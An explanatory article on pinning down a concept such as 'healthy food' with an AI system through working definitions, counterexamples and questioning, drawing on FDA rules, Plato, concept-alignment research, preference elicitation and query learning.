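# Pinning down a concept with an AI system through examples and counterexamples

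## What it means to pin down a concept with an AI system

Pinning down a concept with an AI system means working out, with the system, which cases a word covers and which it leaves out. A person and an AI model (a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data) can use the same word for different sets of cases. Someone who asks a model for a week of healthy food may get baked salmon, or a low-fat breakfast cereal full of sugar. Either answer fits some common idea of "healthy". To find out which idea the person had in mind, the two have to discuss specific foods. They usually write down a definition, look for foods it misclassifies, revise it, and repeat.

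Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, call the underlying problem conceptual misalignment. In their example, a client wants a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client imagines bold shapes and very little text, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both posters fit the request, so the misalignment stays hidden until the client sees the result. Correcting the result is also a slow way to find what went wrong. If the client asks for something "less childish", the system may change the colours when the problem was the amount of text.

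### The parts of a concept: healthy food

Here, a concept is a way of sorting cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, and its boundary separates the two groups. Its extension is all the cases that fall under it. The extension of "healthy food", for example, is every food that counts as healthy, including dishes nobody has cooked yet. Nobody can list all of these, so people write a working definition, a statement of the concept that they expect to revise.

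American food law has defined "healthy" since 1994, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set conditions for printing the word on a package. According to the FDA's *Use of the "Healthy" Claim on Food Labeling*, a food had to stay under limits for total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, and supply at least 10% of the daily reference amount of vitamin A, vitamin C, calcium, iron, protein or fibre. Fatty foods such as salmon, nuts, avocados and olive oil did not qualify. Highly sweetened cereal and fortified white bread qualified because the conditions set no limit on sugar and manufacturers could add vitamins and iron.

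Both groups are counterexamples, meaning cases that a working definition sorts wrongly. The 1994 definition was too narrow because it left out salmon, which belongs, and too broad because it let in sweetened cereal, which does not. Fixing a definition that is too narrow means loosening a condition, while fixing one that is too broad means adding or tightening a condition.

A borderline case is one near the boundary, where the working definition gives no clear answer or people hesitate. The FDA's current criteria allow a dairy product 2.5 grams of added sugar per standard serving. A yogurt with 3 grams fails, but a parent packing a school lunch might well hesitate over it. Someone has to choose where the line goes, and there may be no mistake for a better definition to correct.

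The FDA announced those criteria in December 2024. A food now has to contain a minimum amount from a recommended food group and stay under limits for added sugar, sodium and saturated fat, not counting the saturated fat naturally present in seafood, nuts and seeds. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Final Rule Updates the Healthy Nutrient Content Claim* (2025) says manufacturers could adopt the new criteria from April 28, 2025, but sweetened cereals can keep using the word until February 25, 2028. Between those dates, two packages on the same shelf can both be labeled "healthy" under different definitions.

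One working definition can also depend on another. Texas Public Radio's *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026) describes the US government's first proposed definition of ultraprocessed food. The proposal covers products with artificial colours, sweeteners and preservatives that alter flavour, texture or sweetness, and exempts baby formula and foods that already meet the federal definition of healthy. Any mistake in the definition of "healthy" would then carry over into the definition of "ultraprocessed".

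The FDA says it revised its definition of "healthy" to catch up with nutrition science, which now gives more weight to the type of fat than to the total. So the 1994 text may have accurately stated what regulators meant by "healthy" at the time, and their view of food changed later. When a person revising a definition with a model rejects a case, it can be similarly hard to tell whether the definition missed what she meant or the case changed her mind.

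### The Socratic test of a definition

People have tested definitions on cases since at least the first book of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. Cephalus, a rich old man, remarks that money helps a person avoid cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates turns this into a definition of justice as telling the truth and returning what one has received. He then asks about a man who lends a friend his weapons while sane, goes mad, and wants them back. Returning them would satisfy the definition, but Cephalus immediately agrees that it would not be just, so the definition is too broad.

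The test works because Cephalus can judge the case without a theory of justice. People are often surer about a single case than about the rule that covers it, and the method uses their judgments about cases to correct the rule. This may not end quickly, though. Cephalus's heir Polemarchus takes over the argument and proposes that justice means doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates points out that people misjudge who is good, so a just man might harm good people. Polemarchus amends his definition so that a friend is someone who both seems good and is good. Socrates then asks whether a just man would harm anybody at all, and the amended definition fails too.

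According to teaching notes on Socratic definition from the University of Washington, a definition that is too broad states a condition that is necessary but not sufficient, while one that is too narrow states a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Defining a brother as a sibling, for example, is too broad because sisters are siblings too. The notes add that even a complete list of instances may not settle a definition, because two incompatible definitions can both fit every item on the list. Examples alone may therefore not be enough to teach a model a concept. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about communication. To share its concept of "avocado", one party has to pass on a small seed from which the other can grow the same concept in the world they share, since it cannot hand over a huge set of avocados. A working definition with a few well-chosen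 cases is a seed of this kind.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game that philosophy students play as a pastime, based on the exchange between Socrates and Polemarchus. Their scoring scheme distinguishes two kinds of valid counterexample from challenges that fail because the definition already handles the case correctly or because the case is confused. One model challenged a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity by describing a farm family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human judges rejected the case because two miles can count as close in the countryside. A proposed counterexample must therefore itself be judged. Drucker and Mahowald do not assume that each concept has one final, correct definition. They assume only that people agree, within reasonable limits, on which cases the concept covers, and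 that is enough for work with a model as well.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

It is less clear how much a person shares with an AI model than with another person. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures this as two overlapping sets: H, the concepts humans have, and M, the concepts a machine has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explain that the overlap holds what both know, H − M holds what only humans know, and M − H holds what only the machine knows. They think most research has stayed in the overlap and has tried to force whatever it finds in a machine into terms people already use.

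The picture implies that a person can teach a model a human concept (H to M), such as what one family means by healthy food, or learn a concept that the model already uses (M to H), as when Schut and colleagues taught chess grandmasters ideas drawn from the chess program AlphaZero. The sets are imprecise, since Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably and nobody can count the members of either set, but the picture is a useful reminder that people can also learn concepts from models.

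Pinning down a concept with an AI system also changes the purpose of interpretability, the field that tries to explain in human terms how AI models work, often by searching their internal activity for familiar notions such as truth or sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the field faces a communication problem, because people need to refer to a model's concepts to understand it and convey their own to control it. A researcher who labels activity "sentiment" because it rises and falls with the sentiment of a text assumes that the model's concept and the human one have the same boundary. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that humans and models seem to share would differ on careful inspection, which is part of their case for inventing new words, but they assume this difference and do not measure it.

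Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the gap will close by itself, even if larger models trained on more data have come to share more with people. The first is that models still react to inputs in ways people cannot make sense of, for instance when one meaningless word in a prompt changes the response drastically. The second is that a machine with superhuman ability must, by definition, know how to do something that people do not. This is a good reason to expect M − H to grow, but it has little bearing on everyday concepts, where the gap may well have narrowed. Even so, a model that had learned every common idea of healthy food would still have to find out which of them a given person was using.

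### Why concepts come before values

Misunderstanding someone's concepts can lead to the wrong conclusion about what she wants. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a young child and an adult sharing juice. The child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may disagree about how to divide the juice even though both want to divide it fairly. Rane and colleagues conclude that AI systems and people need to align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. They also cite an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of the pictures.

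Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn the claim into mathematics. One way for a machine to learn what people value is to watch what they do. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes a record of someone's actions, ζ, and asks which reward function R (a score that stands in for the person's values) would best explain them. By Bayes' rule,

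P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ).

To work out P(ζ | R), the chance that someone with those values would act in that way, the observer needs a model of how the person plans. The usual assumption is that she plans with T, the true dynamics of the situation, which specify what each action leads to. Real people plan with a simpler picture, which Rane and colleagues call a construal and write as T̃. It leaves out distinctions the person has not noticed or does not have. For example, if someone stands in a bike lane without knowing it is one, an observer who assumes she knows may infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

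In a longer example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she has the concept "building one can walk through" concludes that she prefers fast food. The observer can avoid this mistake by inferring her values R and her construal T̃ together from her behavior ζ, as P(R, T̃ | ζ).

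Rane and colleagues also put a ceiling on the damage. The reward at stake between an observer who assumes T and one who allows for T̃ is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × the largest difference between T and T̃ over all situations and actions,

where R_max is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future reward. With γ at 0.9 the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900, so a small misreading can cost a great deal when the future counts heavily. This is a worst case, and Rane and colleagues used simulated mazes to see whether the error occurs in practice. The mazes contain solid blocks, some with a light-blue "notch" that a walker can pass through. One simulated walker prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but treats every block as solid. In one maze she can reach pink without a notch, and does. In the other two she cannot, and settles for yellow. An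 observer that models only rewards counts two visits to yellow against one to pink and concludes, with confidence, that she prefers yellow. The joint observer gets it right. If she does not see the notches, the visits to yellow reveal nothing about her preference, and the one maze in which she had a choice decides the matter.

People reason in much the same way. Of 100 participants who watched the same paths, 70% named the right goal in this hard case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint observer and at 0.76 with the observer that models only rewards, though correlations over just four scenarios are weak evidence. The experimenters knew in advance which single feature a walker might overlook and built it into the program. Outside a maze, people might overlook countless features, and Rane and colleagues accept that their simple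 model would not handle them.

An assistant could make the same error with a shopper who learned that "healthy" means low in fat, and who therefore buys sweetened low-fat cereal instead of salmon and nuts. If the assistant assumes she shares the FDA's current concept of "healthy", it will conclude that she cares more about sugar than her health and keep recommending sugary food. She does value her health, but her concept of healthy food differs from the FDA's, which the assistant could have learned by asking her whether salmon is healthy.

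"Prerequisite" is still a somewhat stronger word than the experiment supports. The successful observer worked out the concepts and values together from the same actions, rather than settling the concepts first. Shared concepts also don't guarantee shared values, since two people can agree on which foods are healthy and disagree about whether to eat them. But the argument does establish that an observer who ignores a person's concepts can confidently draw badly wrong conclusions about her values.

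### Reconciling two vocabularies

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, had earlier proposed that an AI system, whatever it uses for internal reasoning, should also keep a vocabulary of symbols that already mean something to people, and use it to give explanations and take advice. Each symbol needs a grounding, a link from the word to the images, actions or internal states it stands for, which the system can learn from positive and negative examples. The vocabulary will almost always be incomplete, and they describe a problem much like that of the observer in the maze. A system that lacks the concept behind a person's behaviour may explain the behaviour with the concepts it has, without ever detecting that one is missing. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about its interpretation of a person.

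They call the upkeep of such a vocabulary vocabulary reconciliation. It includes adding human concepts to the system's vocabulary, teaching people concepts that they lack, and correcting a word that the two sides ground differently. These jobs correspond to H − M, M − H and the overlap in Kim's picture, and the overlap is where the work usually begins, with a word such as "healthy" that both sides already use. In order, the steps are:

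1. Draft a working definition and choose the cases to ask about.
2. Compare the person's verdicts with the model's, and revise the definition where they disagree.
3. Decide when further revision is no longer worth the effort.
4. Test the model on held-out cases, which the person has judged but which played no part in writing or revising the definition.
5. Where the model's internals are open to inspection, look for the concept there.
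6. Where the model has a useful concept that people lack, work in the other direction and teach it to them.
7. Give the concept a word that both the person and the model can use.

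## Drafting the concept and choosing which cases to ask about

Someone who wants a model to share her idea of healthy food can write a working definition herself, label foods as healthy or unhealthy and let the model infer the rule, or let the model interview her. Whichever she chooses, she will lose patience long before she has considered every food, so it matters a great deal which cases she is asked about.

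### Writing a definition or labelling examples

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labelling and writing as ways to build a comment filter. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and built filters for the comments they did not want. Each participant first sorted 100 comments into "keep" and "remove", which gave the researchers an answer key for that person. The participants then spent 15 minutes on each of three systems. One learned from comments they labelled, another applied keyword rules they wrote, and the third gave their written descriptions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

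The written descriptions generally produced the best filters in the least time. They caught more unwanted comments than labels or rules did, with about the same share of wrongful removals. But participants found labelling easiest when they recognised an unwanted comment on sight but could not say what was wrong with it. Rules were easiest for a particular topic or event, and descriptions for a preference that was clear and general. A shopper who avoids palm oil can therefore write a rule, while one who just has a feel for which snacks are "too processed" may do better labelling examples.

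Written descriptions did better at first, but their precision and recall often levelled off within five minutes, and participants began pasting misclassified comments into their descriptions as examples. Participants had also judged 100 comments before writing anything, which probably helped them write better descriptions. A description of a sentence or two with a handful of judged cases seems a better start than either alone.

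### Letting the model ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the interview in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks a person questions, then uses the transcript to predict how she would judge new cases. They wanted the method to match her judgments closely while taking little of her time and effort.

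The model generated three kinds of question. Some were open, such as which hobbies a person enjoys and why. Others were yes/no, such as whether the person likes reading about health and wellness. For the third kind, the model made up a specific case, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine", and the person said whether it interested them. People could answer at any length, and their reasons were sometimes more informative than their verdicts. For example, one participant had no problem with stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company, which showed that motive mattered to them.

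The bread example comes from one of the study's three tasks, predicting when a person would think it ethical to steal a loaf. The other two were predicting which online articles a person would want to read and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. Li and colleagues recruited 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each participant spent five minutes specifying what they wanted, and then the participant and GPT-4 separately judged a set of held-out cases.

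For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, others labelled news articles drawn at random from a pool of 160,000. Another group labelled articles chosen for variety by a program that sorted the pool into 15 clusters and took from each in turn. The score was the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues tracked this score minute by minute, so that a method also got credit for learning quickly.

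All three kinds of question did better than asking nothing in every task, although with email addresses only the invented cases did so by a statistically significant margin. GATE did better than written paragraphs in only 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 when speed counted. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, but the sample was too small to be sure of this for moral judgments. In the article task, the interviews, especially those with open questions, did significantly better than either form of labelling. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

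In the email task, the model's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information about the person. This could be noise, but some participants had described preferences they did not have. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". She had presumably been thinking of familiar addresses when she wrote the rule. An interview could also have distorted people's views by pushing them towards the model's, but participants who had talked to the model gave much the same verdicts as those who had only written a paragraph.

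GATE used a 2023 model with a simple instruction to ask informative questions, but later work suggests that such an instruction is not enough. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on household tasks in which they had to discover a user's preferences by asking. The prompted models asked too few questions and then failed to follow the answers properly. Patel and colleagues trained a model to imitate a "teacher" that had extra information, and to ask a question when it needed the answer to predict what the teacher would do. The trained model's rate of satisfying new users' preferences was 6.1% higher than a prompted model's.

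*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) presents a benchmark for finding out unstated preferences, in which the user normally answers questions but volunteers nothing. In one variant, the user could also comment freely on the model's draft summaries of a text, and success rates rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. So most of the models could write the right summary once they had the user's preferences, and the hard part was getting them. This fits poorly with Patel and colleagues' finding that models ignore what users tell them, though a household chore with many steps leaves more room to forget an instruction than a single summary does.

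Training can also change how a model words its questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes training Gemma, a small Google model, to ask about a user's profile. Its score on ROUGE, which measures shared wording between a generated text and a reference text, rose from 0.4 to 0.68. But the users were simulated, and a question can resemble a good one without helping anyone. Li and colleagues had also simulated people, and found that GPT-4 imitated human answers well about articles and email addresses but poorly about stealing bread, so questions about moral concepts, at least, still need to be put to real people.

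### Two kinds of question

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a mathematical account of learning a concept by asking questions. The learner can ask whether a single case falls under the concept (a *membership question*) or whether a whole definition is right (an *equivalence question*). If the definition is wrong, the teacher has to supply a counterexample.

In her poker example, the hidden concept is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership question might show a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. An equivalence question might propose that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can use the same two hands to show that this definition is too broad, because the twos meet it and lose. The teacher could also show that it is too narrow, using a hand with no pair that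 wins because its queen beats the other hand's jack.

A person can answer membership questions much more reliably than she can confirm a definition, as Cephalus did when he judged the case of the borrowed weapons. To confirm a definition of healthy food, she would have to be right about every food it covers and every food it leaves out, including many she has never thought of. In practice she checks the few that come to mind and says yes if they fit. The participant who wrote the rule about ".com or co.uk" had in effect approved a wrong definition of her own concept. A "no" is more reliable than a "yes" because it usually means she has thought of a counterexample, which only requires judging a single case.

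Angluin herself warned that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence questions from a human expert. As a practical substitute, she suggested drawing cases at random and asking the expert to classify each one. If a definition is wrong about at least a fraction ε of all cases, the chance that it survives q random cases without a counterexample is at most

(1 − ε)^q.

If a definition is wrong about 5% of cases, the chance of finding no counterexample falls below 5% after 59 random cases. So finding none among 59 random foods is good evidence that the definition is wrong about fewer than 5% of foods. It is weaker evidence that the definition is right about borderline foods, because most random foods are easy cases, such as apples and doughnuts.

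She also defined two narrower questions. One asks whether a definition includes something it should not, and the other asks whether it leaves out something it should include. Both are easy to put in ordinary speech. For example, "Can you think of anything this lets in that you wouldn't call healthy?" prompts a person to look for a counterexample, whereas "Is this right?" encourages her to agree.

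### How many questions a concept takes

The number of questions the model needs depends mostly on what it can assume about the concept. Suppose a woman counts a yogurt as healthy if its added sugar is at or below some limit, and the limit is one of 64 values, from 0 to 6.3 grams in steps of 0.1. The model can show her a yogurt with added sugar in the middle of that range. If she accepts it, her limit is at least that high, and if she rejects it, her limit is lower. Either answer rules out half of the possible limits. If her limit is 2.5 grams, the exchange runs as follows.

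| Question | Added sugar in the yogurt | Her verdict | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 g | not healthy | 0 to 3.1 g (32 values) |
| 2 | 1.6 g | healthy | 1.6 to 3.1 g (16 values) |
| 3 | 2.4 g | healthy | 2.4 to 3.1 g (8 values) |
| 4 | 2.8 g | not healthy | 2.4 to 2.7 g (4 values) |
| 5 | 2.6 g | not healthy | 2.4 or 2.5 g (2 values) |
| 6 | 2.5 g | healthy | 2.5 g (1 value) |

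Six questions are enough because 64 is 2^6. Angluin describes a more general form of halving that uses equivalence questions. The learner proposes a definition that includes a case whenever more than half of the remaining candidate definitions include it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so N candidates take about log₂ N questions.

This assumes that every answer is right. If each of the six independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A 10% error rate is realistic. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time. They were least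 consistent on comparisons close to their own decision boundary, as estimated from their other choices. Some of these changes may have been real changes of mind, but a model can't distinguish those from mistakes if it asks each question only once.

Halving leads straight to the boundary, where people waver most but mistakes move the limit least. If she gets one answer wrong and the rest right, the final limit ends up right next to the yogurt she misjudged. A mistake on the 2.6-gram yogurt moves the limit by only 0.1 grams. An absent-minded "healthy" for the 3.2-gram yogurt in the first question puts it at 3.2, and her five later answers, all correct, fit that limit, so she couldn't detect the mistake from her answers. The early questions are therefore worth repeating, even though they seem easy.

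The model could also ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This would take 18 questions and, if the errors were independent, raise the chance of getting all six results right from 53% to about 84%. But people who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left to make repeated questions harder to recognise.

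The sugar limit is easy to find because the model can assume that if 2 grams is acceptable, so is 1. Without such an assumption, it may need to ask about every case. Suppose the model describes foods by five yes/no attributes, such as whether they are sweetened, salty, creamy, wholegrain and packaged. This gives 2^5 = 32 kinds of food. A concept can include or exclude each kind independently, so there are 2^32 possible concepts, or about 4.3 billion. Each question can still halve the number of remaining concepts, but it takes 32 halvings to get down to one, so the model has to ask about every kind. After 31 answers, two concepts still fit her answers, and they disagree about the last kind of food. At an error rate of 10% per answer, the chance of getting all 32 right is about 3%.

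Suppose her concept is a list of requirements, so that each attribute must be present, must be absent or makes no difference. This modest assumption reduces the number of possible concepts to 3^5 = 243. Starting from one food she accepts, the model can find her concept with five more questions by changing one attribute at a time. Say she accepts a bowl of plain, unpackaged wholegrain porridge. The five questions are about the same porridge with syrup, with a lot of salt, with cream, with refined grain, and from a packet. If she rejects the first four and accepts the last, her concept requires food to be wholegrain, unsweetened, unsalted and not creamy, and packaging is irrelevant.

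Starting from an accepted food can greatly reduce the number of questions. Angluin proves that if a concept contains exactly one of 2^n possible cases, a learner may need 2^n − 1 questions to find it, because each "no" rules out only one case. With five attributes that is 31 questions, compared with five for a model that starts from the porridge. This is a good reason to ask the person for a clear example before anything else.

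The assumption can also be false. She might accept syrup or salt in her porridge, but not both. She would accept each change if asked about it separately, and the model would wrongly infer that neither mattered. A few cases that combine two changes would expose the mistake.

### Finding cases worth asking about

A common way to choose cases from a large unlabelled pool is *uncertainty sampling*. A model estimates how likely each case is to fall under the concept, and the person judges the cases with the least certain estimates. Wang and colleagues' labelling system did this by asking about comments whose estimated probability was closest to 0.5. Agile Deliberation, a system for defining visual concepts, similarly selects borderline images for a person to judge.

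Uncertainty sampling selects cases that are borderline for the model, which may not be borderline for the person. If a model wrongly assigns a 95% probability to sweetened low-fat cereal being healthy, uncertainty sampling will rarely select that case, so the mistake may never be corrected. Uncertainty sampling may also help less with language models than one would expect. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found little difference between random, varied and uncertain examples for such models, and they found no significant difference in their own exploratory runs with simulated people. Adding a few random or deliberately varied cases takes little effort and can help catch confident mistakes.

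Pairs that differ in one feature, like the two bowls of porridge with and without syrup, show the model why a verdict changed. When a person rejects a sweet, salty, packaged cereal, any of the three features could be the reason. If she accepts the same cereal without the sugar, the reason was its sweetness. A pool of real foods may not contain such a pair, so someone has to make it up. Angluin saw the same problem in medicine, where a learning system might need an X-ray with a particular combination of features and have no way of producing one.

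Language models can now write such cases on request, at least where words can describe them. This let Li and colleagues ask about stolen bread and email addresses, for which they had no ready pool of examples. But a model's cases reflect its own version of the concept, and its questions may keep returning to the meaning of a word to which it already assigns the highest probability. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) proposes a remedy similar to halving. The model generates many interpretations that fit what the person has said so far, weights them roughly equally, and picks a question that will separate them. Unlikely interpretations are then considered too, provided the model generates them. Model-written counterexamples also tend to get worse as a model produces more of them.

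### Borderline cases written and checked by models

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) automates both the writing and the checking of borderline cases in order to train guardrails, small models that check whether a chatbot's output complies with a policy. The method needs only a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples.

1. A language model lists the dimensions along which cases can vary in ways that affect the verdict, and a range of possibilities for each.
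2. The program picks a dimension, a possibility and a verdict at random. The model then writes a case that should only just deserve that verdict, together with its reasons.
3. An "advocate" model defends the verdict and never changes its position, while two "judge" models decide for themselves, over at most two rounds.
4. If both judges agree with the verdict, the case joins the training data. If not, the model rewrites the case in light of their objections, and the program discards it if repeated attempts fail.

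In one comparison on human-labelled test cases, a model trained on cases that had passed the debate was 85% accurate, compared with 58% when the cases were not checked and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. Evidently, the first draft of a borderline case often has the wrong label, and the model that wrote it is poor at detecting the error.

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 cases for each of four policies and used them to train several models. Training raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on human-labelled tests from between 52% and 80% to between 87% and 96%. The trained GPT-4.1-nano beat GPT-5-mini, the larger model that had written the cases, by 89% to 73% on recognising health advice, but the two were within two percentage points of each other on the other policies. The test sets had only 112 to 200 cases each, and both researchers work at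 Plurai, the company behind the method.

For someone trying to pin down her own concept, the more serious problem is that the models settle borderline cases without her. One policy required a chatbot to give a particular response if a user repeated or rephrased the same message three times. In a generated case, a user asked whether adding bets to a combined wager would increase the payout, then whether adding them would decrease it, and then whether removing bets would decrease it. One judge thought these were the same question in different words. The policy does not specify whether such questions count as rephrasings, but its author could have decided quickly. Instead, the model removed the second question and added one about cashing out early, which made the case much easier.

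The debate thus keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but it can throw away the cases that most need a human answer. The disagreements would make a good list of questions for the person. Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates about a policy on research plans, and in over 30% of them the judges disagreed, changed their minds or agreed on a verdict other than the intended one. Some of these cases were probably badly written, but the person could sort those from the real borderline cases faster than she could think of borderline cases herself.

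### Explaining why a case is borderline

A person who sees two nearly identical cases may not notice how they differ, or why the model is asking. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) studied this problem in software testing. Programs often fail at the point where their behaviour changes, so testers look there for pairs of similar inputs that produce different outputs. An email checker, for example, accepts an address that begins "a.b" but rejects the same address with two dots between the letters.

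Akbarova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a short explanation for each of 20 such pairs, and asked 27 software professionals to rate the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. The participants did not know that a language model had written them. Of the ratings, 63.5% were in the top two of five grades and 17% were in the bottom two. One explanation, which was rated much lower than the rest, claimed that going from the year 199 to the year 200 changed the year in the output from three digits to four, although both outputs, "0199" and "0200", had four digits. Interviews with six of the participants showed that even small factual errors quickly damaged their trust.

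From the ratings and interviews, Akbarova and colleagues drew up seven requirements for such explanations:

- enough detail for the reader's level of expertise, with more available on request;
- references to standards or other authorities;
- a predictable order, starting with what is valid and moving on to what is not;
- further examples on both sides of the boundary;
- the assumptions behind the claim that there is a boundary;
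- a chance to question the explanation in conversation;
- a place within the tools people already use.

Most of these also apply to healthy food. A model that asks about a yogurt with 2.6 grams of added sugar could explain that it has just accepted an otherwise identical one with 2.5 grams and is assuming that sugar is what matters, so the person can object to the assumption. References to authority need more care. An email checker has a standard to comply with, but a shopper who hears that the FDA's limit is 2.5 grams may adopt it, and the model will then have learned the FDA's concept instead of hers. The study also measured only what people thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their decisions.

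### Asking for a missing word

So far, the model's list of attributes has included every feature that matters. If the list leaves out sugar, the model can't recover the concept, whichever questions it asks about the listed attributes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a system could detect such a gap and ask a person to fill it.

Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. A user asks why the system made the character jump instead of just walking left. The system can find that walking left fails by running the game, but it has to explain the failure in the user's vocabulary, a list of concepts, such as "on the top platform", that it has learned to recognise. To do this, it looks for a condition that walking left requires but the situation does not meet.

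1. List every concept that is absent from the situation where walking left fails. Any of them could be the missing condition.
2. Find situations in which walking left works, and cross off every concept that is absent from one of them. The action works without that concept, so it cannot be a requirement.
3. If concepts remain after enough tries, offer the likeliest as the explanation, for example that there must be no skull immediately to the left.
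4. If the list is empty, the vocabulary has no word for the difference. Show the user the failing situation next to one where the action works, and ask her to name something that is present in the second and absent from the first.
5. Show her more situations where the action works, and check that what she named is present in each. If it is absent from one, ask her for another concept.

Asking the user for more concepts would be easier, but *Bridging the Gap* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, points out that she might respond with irrelevant ones. Comparing the failing situation with a working one narrows her search, especially if the system picks a working one that is very similar. The system could also highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to its decision.

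The same procedure works on food. Suppose a model describes food only by whether it is low in fat, low in salt or high in fibre. A shopper accepts plain porridge but rejects a sweetened bran cereal. The model's list cannot explain the rejection, because the cereal has all three properties. The model presents the two foods together and asks what desirable property the porridge has that the cereal lacks. She says that it has no added sugar, and the model checks this against other foods she has accepted. If she has accepted a sweetened yogurt, "no added sugar" cannot be a strict requirement, and the model has to ask again.

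A robot can find a missing concept by comparing its own plan with a person's demonstration. In *Interactive Learning of State Representation through Natural Language Instruction and Explanation* (2017), a person teaches a robot to heat water, but the robot has no concept of "hot". Its plan leaves out moving the cup to the oven and pressing the button, because those steps achieve nothing it can represent. The robot describes how the demonstration differs from its plan and asks what the extra steps are for. From the person's reply, it adds "high temperature" to its vocabulary. It still has to learn to recognise hot water, which the researchers call a challenging problem in itself.

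A system that makes mistakes in recognising its concepts can also go wrong in step 2. If it overlooks the fibre in one accepted food, it may wrongly rule out fibre as a requirement and then ask the user for a word it already has. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore suggest lowering a concept's probability with each piece of evidence against it, and discarding it only when the probability is low enough. Their method also assumes that the user already has the missing concept and just hasn't mentioned it. If she doesn't have it, the system would have to teach it to her and find an intuitive name for it, and they knew of no general method for doing this.

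## Revising the definition after a disagreement

A person and a model judging the same cases will disagree on some of them, but the working definition is not always at fault. Suppose a shopper's definition requires healthy food to consist mostly of whole ingredients and contain no added sugar. The model classifies a fruit smoothie as healthy, and she disagrees. Their disagreement could have at least four causes, and only two of them call for changing the definition.

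### Four causes of a disagreement

She may have made a slip, such as mistaking the smoothie for a milkshake. If so, she should correct her verdict and leave the definition alone. It makes sense to rule this out first, because people's verdicts are often inconsistent, as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

The definition may have a gap. It rules out added sugar but leaves open whether a smoothie that is very sweet from fruit alone should count, so the model had to guess. The shopper now has to decide what she means and amend the definition to match.

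The model may also have misapplied a clear definition. If the smoothie's label lists syrup, the definition already excludes the smoothie. The fix is to get the model to apply the existing definition, for instance by having it check each ingredient in turn, giving it the smoothie as a worked example, or using a more capable model. Adding a clause about syrup in smoothies would make the definition longer without changing what it covers.

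Finally, she may have changed her mind. Perhaps she accepted smoothies last week but has since decided that she would rather eat fruit than drink it. The definition then needs to change, and so do her earlier verdicts on smoothies, because they reflect a concept she has given up. If they stay in the record, the next definition will have to fit contradictory verdicts.

Asking her for a reason and letting her look at the case again can help tell these apart. If she now agrees with the model, her first verdict was a slip. If her reason is already in the definition, the model misapplied it. If her reason is new, either the definition had a gap or she changed her mind, and her earlier verdicts on similar foods can show which. The model's own reason is weaker evidence, since it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. A better test of whether the definition was clear is to give another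 person the definition and the smoothie, but not her verdict, and see whether they agree with her.

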